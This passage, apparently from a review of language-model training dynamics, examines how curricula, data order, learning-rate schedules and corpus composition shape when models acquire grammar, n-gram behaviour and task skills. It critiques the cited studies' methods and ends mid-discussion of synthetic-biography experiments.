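In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on a fixed set of 2,048-token sequences from the Pile. The sequences were in random order for some models and sorted from lowest to highest by one of three scores for others.

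| Score | How a sequence gets its score | Typical text near the start | Typical text near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | Average age at which people learn its words | Dialogue, code, tables of numbers | Medical abstracts, patents, lists of keywords |
| Word frequency | Average commonness of its words, on a logarithmic scale | Code, web addresses, non-English text | Web pages, repetitive strings |
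| Verb variation | Number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs | Markup, lists, code | Web pages, vocabulary lists |

For example, a sequence with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, has a verb-variation score of 50/√100, or 5. If only 10 of the verbs are different, the score is 1.

The word-frequency order puts text with rare words first, the reverse of most curricula. Elgaar and Amiri justify the direction using the loss of trained Pythia models on the text. Sequences with higher scores tended to have a higher loss, with correlations of 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.62 for age of acquisition. Each order therefore runs roughly from predictable to unpredictable text, and code counts as easy.

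They trained models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens in all four orders, and models with 1 billion weights in the random and verb-variation orders only.

Elgaar and Amiri looked for phases with a hidden Markov model, as van der Wal and colleagues did for their training maps. They described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size, and fitted a single five-state model to the runs from all four orders. The runs went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Models trained in the word-frequency order stayed longer in one middle phase, and those trained in the age-of-acquisition and verb-variation orders stayed longer in another. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting the data changes how long phases last and which data the model is trained on during them, but doesn't create new phases.

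This is some evidence that data order did not create these phases, because four very different streams led through the same states.

This evidence is limited, however. Elgaar and Amiri fitted the joint model only to runs of the smallest language model, which has 14 million weights. A joint model has one set of states and transition probabilities, so it cannot give each data order its own map. It could still have shown that one order skipped or repeated a state, but the method itself produces some of the similarity between orders. All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have determined when some transitions occurred in the Pythia seeds.

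Most importantly, the states summarise weights, not skills. Two runs could learn the same skills in opposite orders while their weights grew in much the same way, and the map would show the same phases for both.

### Selective effects on grammar

Elgaar and Amiri also tested the finished models on BLiMP, and most differences between training orders were small or inconsistent. The table shows some of the larger differences in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the model of the same size trained in random order. The *wh*-question test covers clauses such as *I know what you bought*, where the verb's object has moved to the front. The causative test covers which verbs can take an object (*the storm broke the window*, but not *the storm appeared the window*). The test of superlative quantifiers includes pairs such as *no student read more than two books* and the odd *no student read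 at least two books*.

| Test | Data order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wh*-questions | Verb variation | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +8.8 |
| Causatives | Verb variation | +8.0 | +2.1 | +6.4 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Word frequency | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 | −14.0 |
| Superlative quantifiers | Verb variation | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 | −13.4 |
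| Superlative quantifiers | Age of acquisition | −35.6 | +12.0 | −9.9 | −7.7 | −3.9 | −9.0 |

The gain on *wh*-questions and the largest losses on quantifiers were gone in models with 410 million weights. Some of the differences may be noise, because Elgaar and Amiri picked these tests for the differences between orders, and a few of the 67 BLiMP sets would show sizeable differences by chance. They mention training with extra random seeds only for the two smallest sizes. The age-of-acquisition order lowers the quantifier score by 35.6 points at 14 million weights but raises it by 12 points at 31 million, which is hard to explain by the data order.

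Their explanations for the effects are also doubtful. They suggest that the verb-variation order helps with *wh*-questions because the model sees varied verbs early, but they sorted from low scores to high, so the text with the most varied verbs came last. For the losses on quantifiers, they point out that the word-frequency order starts with code, which contains little natural language that could teach a model how quantifiers work. That may be right, but the other two sorted orders also did worse than random order on this test, and the verb-variation order did almost as badly as the word-frequency order.

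These are final accuracies, so they do not show whether sorting changed the order in which the models learned the tests. A table of acquisition times for all 67 sets in each data order would show this.

### A late stage that sorting removed

In the smaller models, sorting had a clearer effect late in training. With randomly ordered data, their loss improved for most of the run and then got worse. This seems to come from the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, this layer has too few dimensions for everything it has to represent, and late in training most of its strength can become concentrated in a few directions.

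Elgaar and Amiri tracked the collapse with a measure called singular entropy. Suppose the layer has r directions, and p_i is the share of the total strength in direction i. The measure is then

Σ p_i ln(r p_i),

which is zero if all directions are equally strong. With four directions, shares of 25% each give 0, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 0.80. In models with up to 160 million weights, this measure rose sharply late in training with random order, but not with any of the sorted orders. At 410 million weights, the orders hardly differed. In the models with 14 to 70 million weights, the individual training steps also tended to be noisier with random order.

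The late decline occurred in the shuffled stream, so it is not an artifact of data order, even though it disappears when the order changes. The model's limited capacity probably caused it. A stage can therefore disappear after a change of order because the new order prevents it, even if the original order did not cause it.

As a control, Elgaar and Amiri trained a model with 31 million weights on the verb-variation order in reverse, from high scores to low. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and question answering, was lower than the ascending-order model's for most of training, and it lacked the ascending order's advantage late in the run. Direction therefore affects accuracy. The reversed run's singular entropy rose earlier and higher than the ascending run's, but it still ended well below that of random order. Much of the protection against collapse may therefore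 come from grouping similar text, whichever group comes first.

Neither direction isolates linguistic difficulty, because sorting the Pile by vocabulary also sorts it by source. The word-frequency order puts most of the GitHub code and StackExchange questions early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. A model trained in this order might learn a point of English grammar late because it started with code, not because the sentences went from easy to hard. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge this and suggest sorting separately within each source, which would keep the mix of sources the same throughout training.

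### Speech sorted by the age of the child

To imitate the order in which children hear language, researchers can sort text by the age of the child who heard it. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) did this in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* with the English part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and their carers. The English part contains about 29 million words, and its transcripts give each child's age almost to the day.

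This is too little text to train a model in a single pass. But if a model goes through an age-sorted collection twenty times, it returns from the oldest children to the youngest nineteen times, which may erase the effect of the order. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the sorted conversations into five blocks and trained GPT-2 models on each block ten times before moving to the next. They compared this with the reverse order and a random order, divided and repeated in the same way.

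They also had GPT-4 write a second collection of the same size, called TinyDialogues, with conversations for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The table gives the results for both collections, with the standard deviation over three seeds. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP but with simpler words. The word-similarity score is the correlation between how similar pairs of words are in the models and how similar people judge them to be.

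| Training data | Order | Zorro accuracy | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Youngest first | 75.6% ± 1.2 | 0.20 |
| CHILDES | Oldest first | 77.6% ± 1.3 | 0.20 |
| CHILDES | Random | 76.9% ± 1.1 | 0.19 |
| TinyDialogues | Youngest first | 78.2% ± 0.1 | 0.32 |
| TinyDialogues | Oldest first | 77.7% ± 0.2 | 0.32 |
| TinyDialogues | Random | 79.5% ± 2.1 | 0.34 |

With the real conversations, the natural order (youngest first) gave the lowest grammar score. Feng and colleagues' statistical tests count every difference in Zorro scores as significant, but those tests treat each test sentence as separate evidence and don't measure whether the difference would recur with new seeds. The 2-point gap between youngest first and oldest first is about twice its standard error, with only three runs on each side, so it could easily be chance.

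The order did affect the training loss. When the models started with the youngest children, the loss on the current text fluctuated in cycles and slowly rose, while in the other two orders it generally fell. The loss on unseen conversations followed a similar course in all three orders, so the rise probably came from the text getting harder, not from the models getting worse. Someone who tracked only the loss on the current text could have mistaken the rise for a stage of development.

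In the earlier paper *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits trained a simple recurrent network on 5 million words of American speech to children. When the speech was ordered by the children's age, youngest first, the network did better at grouping words by meaning but not by grammatical role. Feng's results agree on grammar but not on meaning, since word similarity in Feng's models was the same for youngest first and oldest first. The two studies used different networks, amounts of text and tests, so the benefit of age order might exist only in small recurrent networks or only for broad categories of meaning. Both studies compared fixed orders by how well the models performed, so they don't show whether age order changes what a model learns first.

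### How much age order changes the input

The effect may be small because sorting CHILDES by age does little to order it from simple to complex. In *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, Güven, Rogers and van der Goot (2025) classified 71% of its sentences by grammatical structure, using roughly 300 patterns they wrote. They expected speech to older children to be clearly more complex, but found no clear progression.

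In speech to children, the share of complex sentences, such as those with relative or embedded clauses, rose from 14.6% at ages 1 to 2 to 23.8% at ages 5 to 6. But it was 21% in speech to babies under one, perhaps because adults do not yet adjust their sentences to a listener who can't answer. The share of simple sentences fell after age 2 and rose between 5 and 6. Güven and colleagues suggest that combining 58 collections hides the development of individual children, who reach each milestone at different ages. The recordings also mix activities such as free play and reading aloud, which involve different kinds of sentences.

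By a rough calculation, such a gradient could only slightly change when a skill is learned. Suppose the share of complex sentences rises evenly from 14.6% to 23.8% in an age-ordered run and stays at the average of 19.2% in a shuffled one. If a skill takes a fixed number of complex sentences to learn, and the shuffled run reaches that number 10% of the way through training, the age-ordered run would reach it at about 13% and a run in the reverse order at about 8%.

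A weak gradient can't be the whole explanation, though, because TinyDialogues has a strong gradient and training in age order still did not help. Its average utterance grows from 8 words in the conversations for two-year-olds to 20 in those for fifteen-year-olds, and the number of different words more than quadruples.

Güven and colleagues built a curriculum from the three stages of grammar that Friedmann and colleagues found in Hebrew-speaking children. They trained GPT-2 models on 77 million tokens of text that their patterns could classify, starting with simple sentences, then questions, then complex sentences. This order did not help the models learn grammar. They averaged 69.9% on the BLiMP grammar benchmark over four seeds, compared with 71.1% for models trained on the same sentences in random order. They were also worse at keeping track of objects described in a text (32% against 41%,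 with wide variation between seeds), but somewhat better at predicting people's eye movements while reading.

### Sentence length in artificial languages

In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) used 96 artificial languages that differ only in word order, because it is hard to change one property at a time in natural text. One language puts the verb at the end, like Japanese, and another puts it between subject and object, like English. For each language, they trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on 80,000 sentences of three to eight words, either shuffled or in six stages from shortest to longest. From the second stage on, they mixed in some sentences of every earlier length so the models would not forget them.

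Training on short sentences first generally made the models worse at predicting new sentences of three to eight words. On sentences of nine or ten words, the transformers did about as well or slightly better, but both kinds of recurrent network did worse in most languages. All three kinds of model also became less accurate at spotting grammatical errors. For example, the transformers' accuracy at detecting a verb of the wrong type fell from 81% to 74%.

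The curriculum also changed which languages were easy. El-Naggar and colleagues compared how difficult each of the 96 languages was for the same kind of network with and without the curriculum. For one kind of recurrent network, the correlation between the two sets of difficulties was only 0.04 on sentences of three to eight words, so a language that was relatively easy with shuffled data was no more likely than any other to be easy with sorted data. Changing the data order generally altered the ranking of languages more than changing the random seed did. A ranking that seems to reflect the kind of network can therefore depend heavily on the order of the training data.

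However, this curriculum changed the mix of sentence lengths as well as their order. Each earlier stage lasted two passes, but the last stage, in which three-quarters of the sentences had eight words, continued until the models had gone five passes without improving. The models therefore trained on long sentences more often than on short ones. This imbalance may explain some of the apparent effects of order, including the worse predictions on the test with equal numbers of each length.

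### When training on hard examples helps with easy ones

In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) tried to explain why an easy-to-hard order helps only in some cases. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specific task, rather than pretraining. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights after training on each of three tasks. In the mixed order, half the examples at each stage came from that stage's difficulty level and half were random.

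| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematical word problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

No order was best for all three tasks. Ding and Ye's explanation is based on gradients. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on examples of difficulty i, and let η be the learning rate. A small training step on examples of difficulty j changes the loss on difficulty i by about −η g_i·g_j, where the dot is the dot product of the two gradients. A step on difficulty i itself would change that loss by −η g_i·g_i. They call the ratio of the two the relative transfer:

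Re(i, j) = (g_i·g_j) / (g_i·g_i).

If g_i = (2, 0) and g_j = (1, 3), the ratio is 1/2, so a step on the hard examples helps with the easy ones half as much as a step on the easy ones would. If g_j = (−1, 3), the ratio is −1/2, and training on the hard examples undoes some of what the model has learned from the easy ones.

In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles strongly helped with the easier ones, so a model could stop training on the easier ones without forgetting them. In the other two tasks this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to keep training on easier examples. When Ding and Ye adjusted the mix of examples during training according to the measured transfer, accuracy on the three tasks rose to 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%.

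The measure is less informative about which skill depends on which. The dot product is the same in both directions, so whenever hard examples help with easy ones, easy examples also help with hard ones. The ratios can still differ greatly in size. Once a model solves the easy puzzles well, their gradient is small, and dividing by its square makes the transfer from hard to easy look large.

### One language after another

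Some researchers have tested a much more extreme order, in which a model is trained on all of the text in one language before any in another. People who start a second language after childhood usually master it less well, while adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language completely. Psychologists call these critical-period effects and disagree about whether they come from the brain's maturation or from learning itself, since learning one language might make a network harder to change.

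In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English. Some models alternated between the two languages throughout training, while others made six passes through the German or Finnish text and then six through the English. Both groups trained on the same amount of each language, so only the order differed.

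The models showed neither effect. Models that started English late ended up at least as good at it as models that had alternated between the languages from the beginning, which is the opposite of the human pattern. When the researchers trained models on English first and then stopped it completely, the models rapidly lost nearly everything they had learned about it. Continuing to mix in the first language prevented this loss, but extending training to 48 passes through each language, to give the first more time to become entrenched, did not.

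Constantinescu and colleagues produced both human effects by making the models less able to change. After training on the first language, they penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for it. The models then kept more of the first language and learned the second less well. A stronger penalty preserved the first language almost entirely but blocked most learning of the second.

An extreme data order can create stages as clear as any in children, since the model learns German, then forgets it and learns English. The order determines what the model can do at a given moment, but it makes little difference to how well the model eventually learns the later language. However, the researchers gave the model a new optimiser for the second language, which would normally also restart the learning-rate schedule. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reset either for text that comes late.

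### Late data and a falling learning rate

Most developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the same gradient changes the model less at the end of a run than near the beginning. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that the learning rate therefore acts as a hidden weight on each piece of text. This can matter a great deal when the data is sorted, but it hardly matters when the data is shuffled, because shuffling spreads every kind of text evenly over high and low rates.

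For example, a common schedule follows half a cosine wave from the peak rate down to zero:

η(t) = η₀ (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2,

where η₀ is the peak rate and T is the number of steps. If we add up the learning rates over the whole run, the first tenth of the steps accounts for 19.8% of the total and the last tenth for 0.16%. By this measure, text at the start counts about 120 times as much as text at the end.

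Luo and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from worst to best by an automatic quality score. With a constant learning rate, these models reached a clearly lower loss than models trained on shuffled text. Longer or deeper declines in the learning rate reduced this advantage. The researchers recovered much of it by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak, or by keeping it constant and averaging the weights of the last few checkpoints. Combining sorted text, a moderate decline and weight averaging raised the mean benchmark score by 1.64 percentage points over shuffled text with an ordinary schedule.

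Later work found that the learning rate can reverse which data order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which a model switched from web text to a fixed amount of specialised text, mostly mathematics, late in pretraining. When the learning rate fell throughout this late period, the model learned the mathematics better if that text came earlier, mixed with web text, but when the rate was constant, putting all the mathematics at the end worked best. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra high-quality text in the last tenth of training helped when the rate stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes schedules in which the finished model has the lowest loss on text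 it read well before the end of training, so the end isn't always the best place for valuable data.

This makes it harder to separate the effects of data order from those of data composition. Suppose code makes up 10% of a corpus. In a shuffled run, it gets about 10% of the learning rate summed over training. With the cosine schedule above, it gets 19.8% if it all comes first and 0.16% if it all comes last. The model trains on the same texts in each case, but sorting them has much the same effect as changing their proportions. The comparison is only approximate, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients and because the model can later forget what it learned early.

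Elgaar and Amiri kept Pythia's declining learning rate for all four orders, so this kind of effect was probably present in their sorted runs. The word-frequency and verb-variation orders both put general web pages late, when the rate was low. That might explain why both did worse than random order on superlative quantifiers, which a model presumably learns from ordinary prose. Running the same four orders at a constant learning rate would test this explanation.

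## Training on different corpora and with controlled frequencies

If a model learns common abilities first simply because they are common, changing the proportions of the training data should change the order in which it learns them. The easiest way to change the proportions is to train on a different corpus, which also replaces every batch the model receives. If models trained on two corpora learn the same abilities in the same order, where particular texts appeared in training can't be the reason, but frequency could still be if the two corpora have similar proportions.

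### Grammar on four corpora

Choshen and colleagues trained four small GPT-2 models from different starting weights on Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion words in all. They also trained one model of the same size on each of three other corpora: web pages, film and television subtitles, and news. For each pair of models, they correlated the two models' accuracies on the 67 BLiMP tests at the same training step. A high correlation means that both models tend to score high on the same points of grammar and low on the same others.

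From about step 10,000, the four models trained on the same corpus agreed extremely closely. Models trained on different corpora agreed less, so the corpus mattered more than the starting weights. This gap shrank as training went on, and Choshen and colleagues conclude that the corpus influences the results only slightly.

Models trained on different corpora would tend to converge like this even if frequency alone determined when they learned each construction, so the convergence is not evidence against frequency. Suppose a construction takes a fixed number of examples to learn and is three times as common in subtitles as in news. The subtitle model will learn it first, and the two models will differ on it until the news model learns it too.

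Some of the agreement also comes from the test. A unigram model, which uses only the frequency of each word, gets eight of the 67 sets entirely or almost entirely right and another eight entirely wrong. Early in training, the small GPT-2 model succeeded on six of the first eight and scored 0% on three of the second eight. If two models shared only these nine results, and their scores on the other 58 sets varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, their correlation would still be about 0.63. The most common English words are much the same in any large corpus, so models that favor those words would look alike even if they were trained on different corpora.

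Word frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the same young model succeeded on four of the eight sets that the unigram model got wrong. Choshen and colleagues also compared their models with a 5-gram model trained on the same text. It did poorly on different points of grammar, even when its average score matched theirs, so the difficulty ranking depends on the kind of learner as well as on the text. Two simple measures of complexity, the length of the test sentences and the depth of their grammatical structure, did not predict the ranking well.

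### The n-gram phases on two corpora

Chang and colleagues found that during training, GPT-2's predictions come to resemble those of a unigram model, then a 2-gram model, and so on up to 5-grams. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for this sequence in 1,418 checkpoints. The models included transformers as well as Mamba and RWKV models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Some were trained on the Pile and others on OpenWebText, a replica of GPT-2's web training data.

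The researchers tested the models on about 78,000 words from sentences that were in neither corpus. At each checkpoint, they correlated the log probability that the model gave each word with the word's log n-gram probability. In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for single words and then for progressively longer n-grams. When the correlation with single-word frequency peaked, three simple quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

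The agreement between designs is poor evidence about data order. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves, using six seeds for each of three designs, and models of different designs with the same seed received the same sequences at the same steps. An unusual cluster of text at step 500 could therefore have caused a phase in all three designs at once. Only the agreement between seeds and between corpora is relevant to order, and it was strong. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of these 18 models correlated at 0.93 or more, across both seeds and designs.

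The phases did not start after a fixed amount of text. The Pythia models were trained on about 2 million tokens per step, four times as many as the models trained on OpenWebText. If each phase began after a fixed amount of text, Pythia should have reached it in a quarter of the steps the OpenWebText models took, but it generally needed more steps than they did. The number of weight updates probably matters too, and learning-rate warm-up may also matter.

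The original Pythia models all saw their training data in the same order, but larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, so the position of the texts is a poor explanation for the timing. However, of the two sizes of GPT-2 model trained on OpenWebText, the larger went through the phases later.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be what mainly determines the order, which would make the order intrinsic. But the sequence is equally consistent with an effect of the data's composition, as it was in the reshuffled runs.

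### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Most of the evidence so far concerns grammar and next-word predictions. Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities in their work on the implicit curriculum hypothesis, the idea that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning complex skills after their component skills. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital and translating a word. Another 38 tasks combined these steps, such as turning *run* into *running* and then writing it in capitals. They gave the 91 tasks to ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. The models had trained on different data mixtures.

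A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. The researchers ranked the tasks in each model by when it learned them. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, change the forms of words, and do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic and other difficult tasks came last.

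Liu and colleagues also compared the chained tasks with their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task came no earlier than either part. In 19 cases it came before one of the parts, and in 3 cases, all of which involved finding a first letter, it came before both. A chained task that strictly depended on its parts could not come before either of them, so either the dependency is loose or the tests of the parts are harder than the parts themselves. For instance, the test for first letters includes whole sentences such as *the cat went up the tree*, whereas the chained tasks use single words or names. The 54 cases in the expected order are only weak evidence of dependency, because a two-step task is harder whether or not it depends on its parts.

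The agreement between models depends heavily on how the researchers defined the time of learning. They tried four definitions on 36 pairs of models:

| A task counts as learned when accuracy | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| Reaches 80% and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Reaches half of the model's best score on the task | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
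| Reaches 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best score without being able to do the task. Evanson and colleagues had the same problem with their weakest grammar probes. But with the fixed thresholds, Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned into a single group at the end of its ranking, which can raise the correlation between models that fail the same tasks. Twelve of the chained tasks require the model to spell its answer backwards, and accuracy on such tasks was usually zero throughout training. If two models fail the same 12 of 91 tasks and learn the other 79 in unrelated orders, their rankings still have a correlation of about 0.34. If they fail the same 30 tasks, it is about 0.69. Some of the 0.81 correlation therefore reflects agreement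 about which tasks are too hard, not the order in which the models learned the rest. A relative threshold removes most of this shared group, which may be partly why the correlations drop.

Comparing only the tasks that both models eventually master would avoid both problems. If the best score is close to 100%, then 80% accuracy and 80% of the best score are nearly the same, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

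The checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so the study cannot separate skills that a model learns between one checkpoint and the next. Pythia trains on its first 20 billion tokens in about 10,000 steps, and by then the probe results of van der Wal and colleagues had mostly levelled off. The study therefore covers a later period of training than the work on n-grams and grammar.

### A model whose data changed partway

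One of the ten models was not trained on a stationary stream. In *Crystal*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained this model, which has about 7 billion weights, first mostly on natural language and then mostly on computer code. Code made up about 5% of the first 345 billion tokens and 63% of the next 927 billion. Liu and colleagues followed each model for up to a trillion tokens, so the switch falls about a third of the way through the period they studied. *LLM360* (2023), a report on the project that released the model, states that the natural language in the second stage came from the unused half of the first stage's corpus. The switch therefore changed the share of natural language but not its source.

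This makes Crystal a natural test of whether a large change in the data disturbs the order of learning. The table compares it with Amber, a model of the same size from the same project, trained mainly on natural language. The figures are correlations between the orders of learning, calculated with the fixed 80% threshold.

| Compared with | Amber | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.76 |
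| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Crystal's average agreement with the other models is almost the same as Amber's and slightly above the average for all pairs. A twelvefold increase in the share of code did not noticeably change the order in which the model passed the fixed threshold.

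The test is less demanding than it seems, because almost all the tasks are in natural language. When the share of natural language fell from 95% to 37%, every construction and fact in that text became about 2.6 times rarer. If frequency sets the order, Crystal should have learned all the remaining tasks more slowly but in the same order. Switching from news to film dialogue, or from text about France to text about Peru, would be a better test because it would change how common natural-language skills are relative to one another.

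Relative thresholds give a different result. When a task counts as learned at half of the model's best score, Amber's correlations with three Pythia models are between 0.70 and 0.76, but Crystal's are between 0.34 and 0.41. The switch might be responsible. If code raised Crystal's best scores on some tasks late in training, the model would reach half of those scores later. But Amber and Crystal also differ in other ways, and nobody has trained a copy of Crystal on the same data in shuffled order.

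### Why different corpora give similar orders

Most large English corpora are similar in what is common and what is rare. Simple sentences outnumber sentences with relative clauses in news, novels and web pages, and *Paris* is more common than *Ouagadougou* in all of them. These shared frequencies could lead models trained on different corpora to learn in the same order. Many researchers treat such agreement as a sign that the order comes from the model or the task, but that would follow only if the corpora's frequencies differed greatly.

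Michaelov and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the n-gram counts swapped, using counts from OpenWebText to explain the predictions of models trained on the Pile, and the reverse. The results hardly changed. Word frequencies and 5-gram probabilities in the two corpora are evidently so similar that either set can replace the other, so training on both is a weak test of whether frequency matters.

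The differences in skills' frequencies between corpora also have to be large compared with the differences between skills. Suppose the logarithms of skills' frequencies are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of ten, and each corpus randomly shifts every skill's frequency up or down, typically by a factor of two. The log frequencies in two such corpora would have a correlation of about 0.92. Models that learned purely in order of frequency would then learn skills in very similar orders from both, even though many skills would be several times as common in one corpus as in the other. Liu and colleagues found lower correlations than this, so frequency could still have a large effect on the order of learning.

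To separate the explanations, researchers have to change the relative frequencies by much more than they vary across natural corpora. In *Do Construction Distributions Shape Formal Language Learning In German BabyLMs?*, Bunzeck, Duran and Zarrieß (2025) did this on a small scale by training small models on German text that children hear or could hear, with markedly different distributions of constructions. These differences had little effect on final accuracy and almost none on the overall course of learning. The models learned syntax better from data with more complex utterances and words better from more fragmentary data.

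Here the composition of the training data changed, but the general course of learning stayed the same. This is better evidence for an intrinsic ordering than any agreement between web corpora. But an overall curve can stay the same while the order in which models learn individual tests changes, as the irregular BLiMP curves in Bunzeck and Zarrieß's earlier work suggest. Changing the mix of utterances also does not remove the strong contrast between common and rare words, or between short and long sequences of words.

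### Removing constructions

A more drastic change is to remove every example of a construction from the training data and train again. If a model needed a fixed number of examples of the construction itself, it should never learn the construction without any.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied an odd English construction in which a singular article goes with a plural noun, as in *a beautiful five days*. They trained models on 100 million words with all examples of the construction removed. The models still learned to prefer correct instances of it, partly because related, more common constructions remained in the data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes similar experiments that filtered out other constructions, such as subjects modified by a prepositional phrase. The filtering had little effect on the models'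 grammatical judgements.

A construction's own frequency can be a poor guide to how much a model can learn about it. In the formula k/(fB), f is the share of sequences that contain the construction, but if related sentences also help, the relevant f may be far higher than that share. Two skills that look equally common may then differ greatly in how much of the data supports them.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tried to find these related sentences without guessing what they would be. They trained five transformers on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 points of grammar from BLiMP. For each point, they scored every training sentence by its influence, an estimate of how much the model's preference for grammatical sentences would change if that sentence had more weight in training. The score depends mainly on whether the sentence's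 gradient points toward better answers on the test pairs. It is similar to the measure Ding and Ye used to compare easy and hard examples.

They set aside every sentence that hand-written rules identified as directly containing the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model with the same starting weights and data order. They trained other models without 60,000 randomly chosen sentences that had the same lengths as the influential ones and similar word frequencies.

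Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones, for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that were influential for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on another point by a median of only 0.3.

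Removing the influential sentences did more damage than removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain their influence. The influential sentences were more similar in structure, and met some or all of the structural conditions for the construction at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples also did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues point out that these were only a fraction of the direct examples, so the rest could have made up for the loss.

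This is a composition effect that ordinary frequency counts would not show. What a model learns about grammar depends on the proportions of its training data, including the proportion of sentences without the construction. The effect also resembles a dependency, since a model can use what it learns from a common construction to learn a rare one. If it must learn the common construction first, the order in which it learns them will be partly intrinsic and partly driven by frequency, and removing the common construction would delay learning of both.

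Dai and colleagues report that Oba and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, found only weak generalisation from indirect evidence. The relative frequency of closely related forms can also affect learning. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, retrained models on altered corpora to see which features of the data the models used to learn that some verbs resist the passive, as in *the meeting lasted an hour* but not *an hour was lasted by the meeting*. According to a review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), how often a verb appears in the active compared with the passive played a significant role, while changes to the evidence about the verb's meaning had less consistent effects.

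These experiments mostly compare how well models know a construction at the end of training, not when they learn it. A model that lacks direct examples might reach the same accuracy much later, which would change the order of learning without changing the final score. Testing the filtered models at many checkpoints would show whether this happens.

### Facts that differ only in frequency

Constructions differ in both frequency and complexity, and it is hard to change one without changing the other. Invented facts avoid this problem. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) used generated short biographies of people who don't exist. Each gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, in varied wording. The biographies are equally complex and none helps to predict another, so only frequency can affect which ones a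 model learns.

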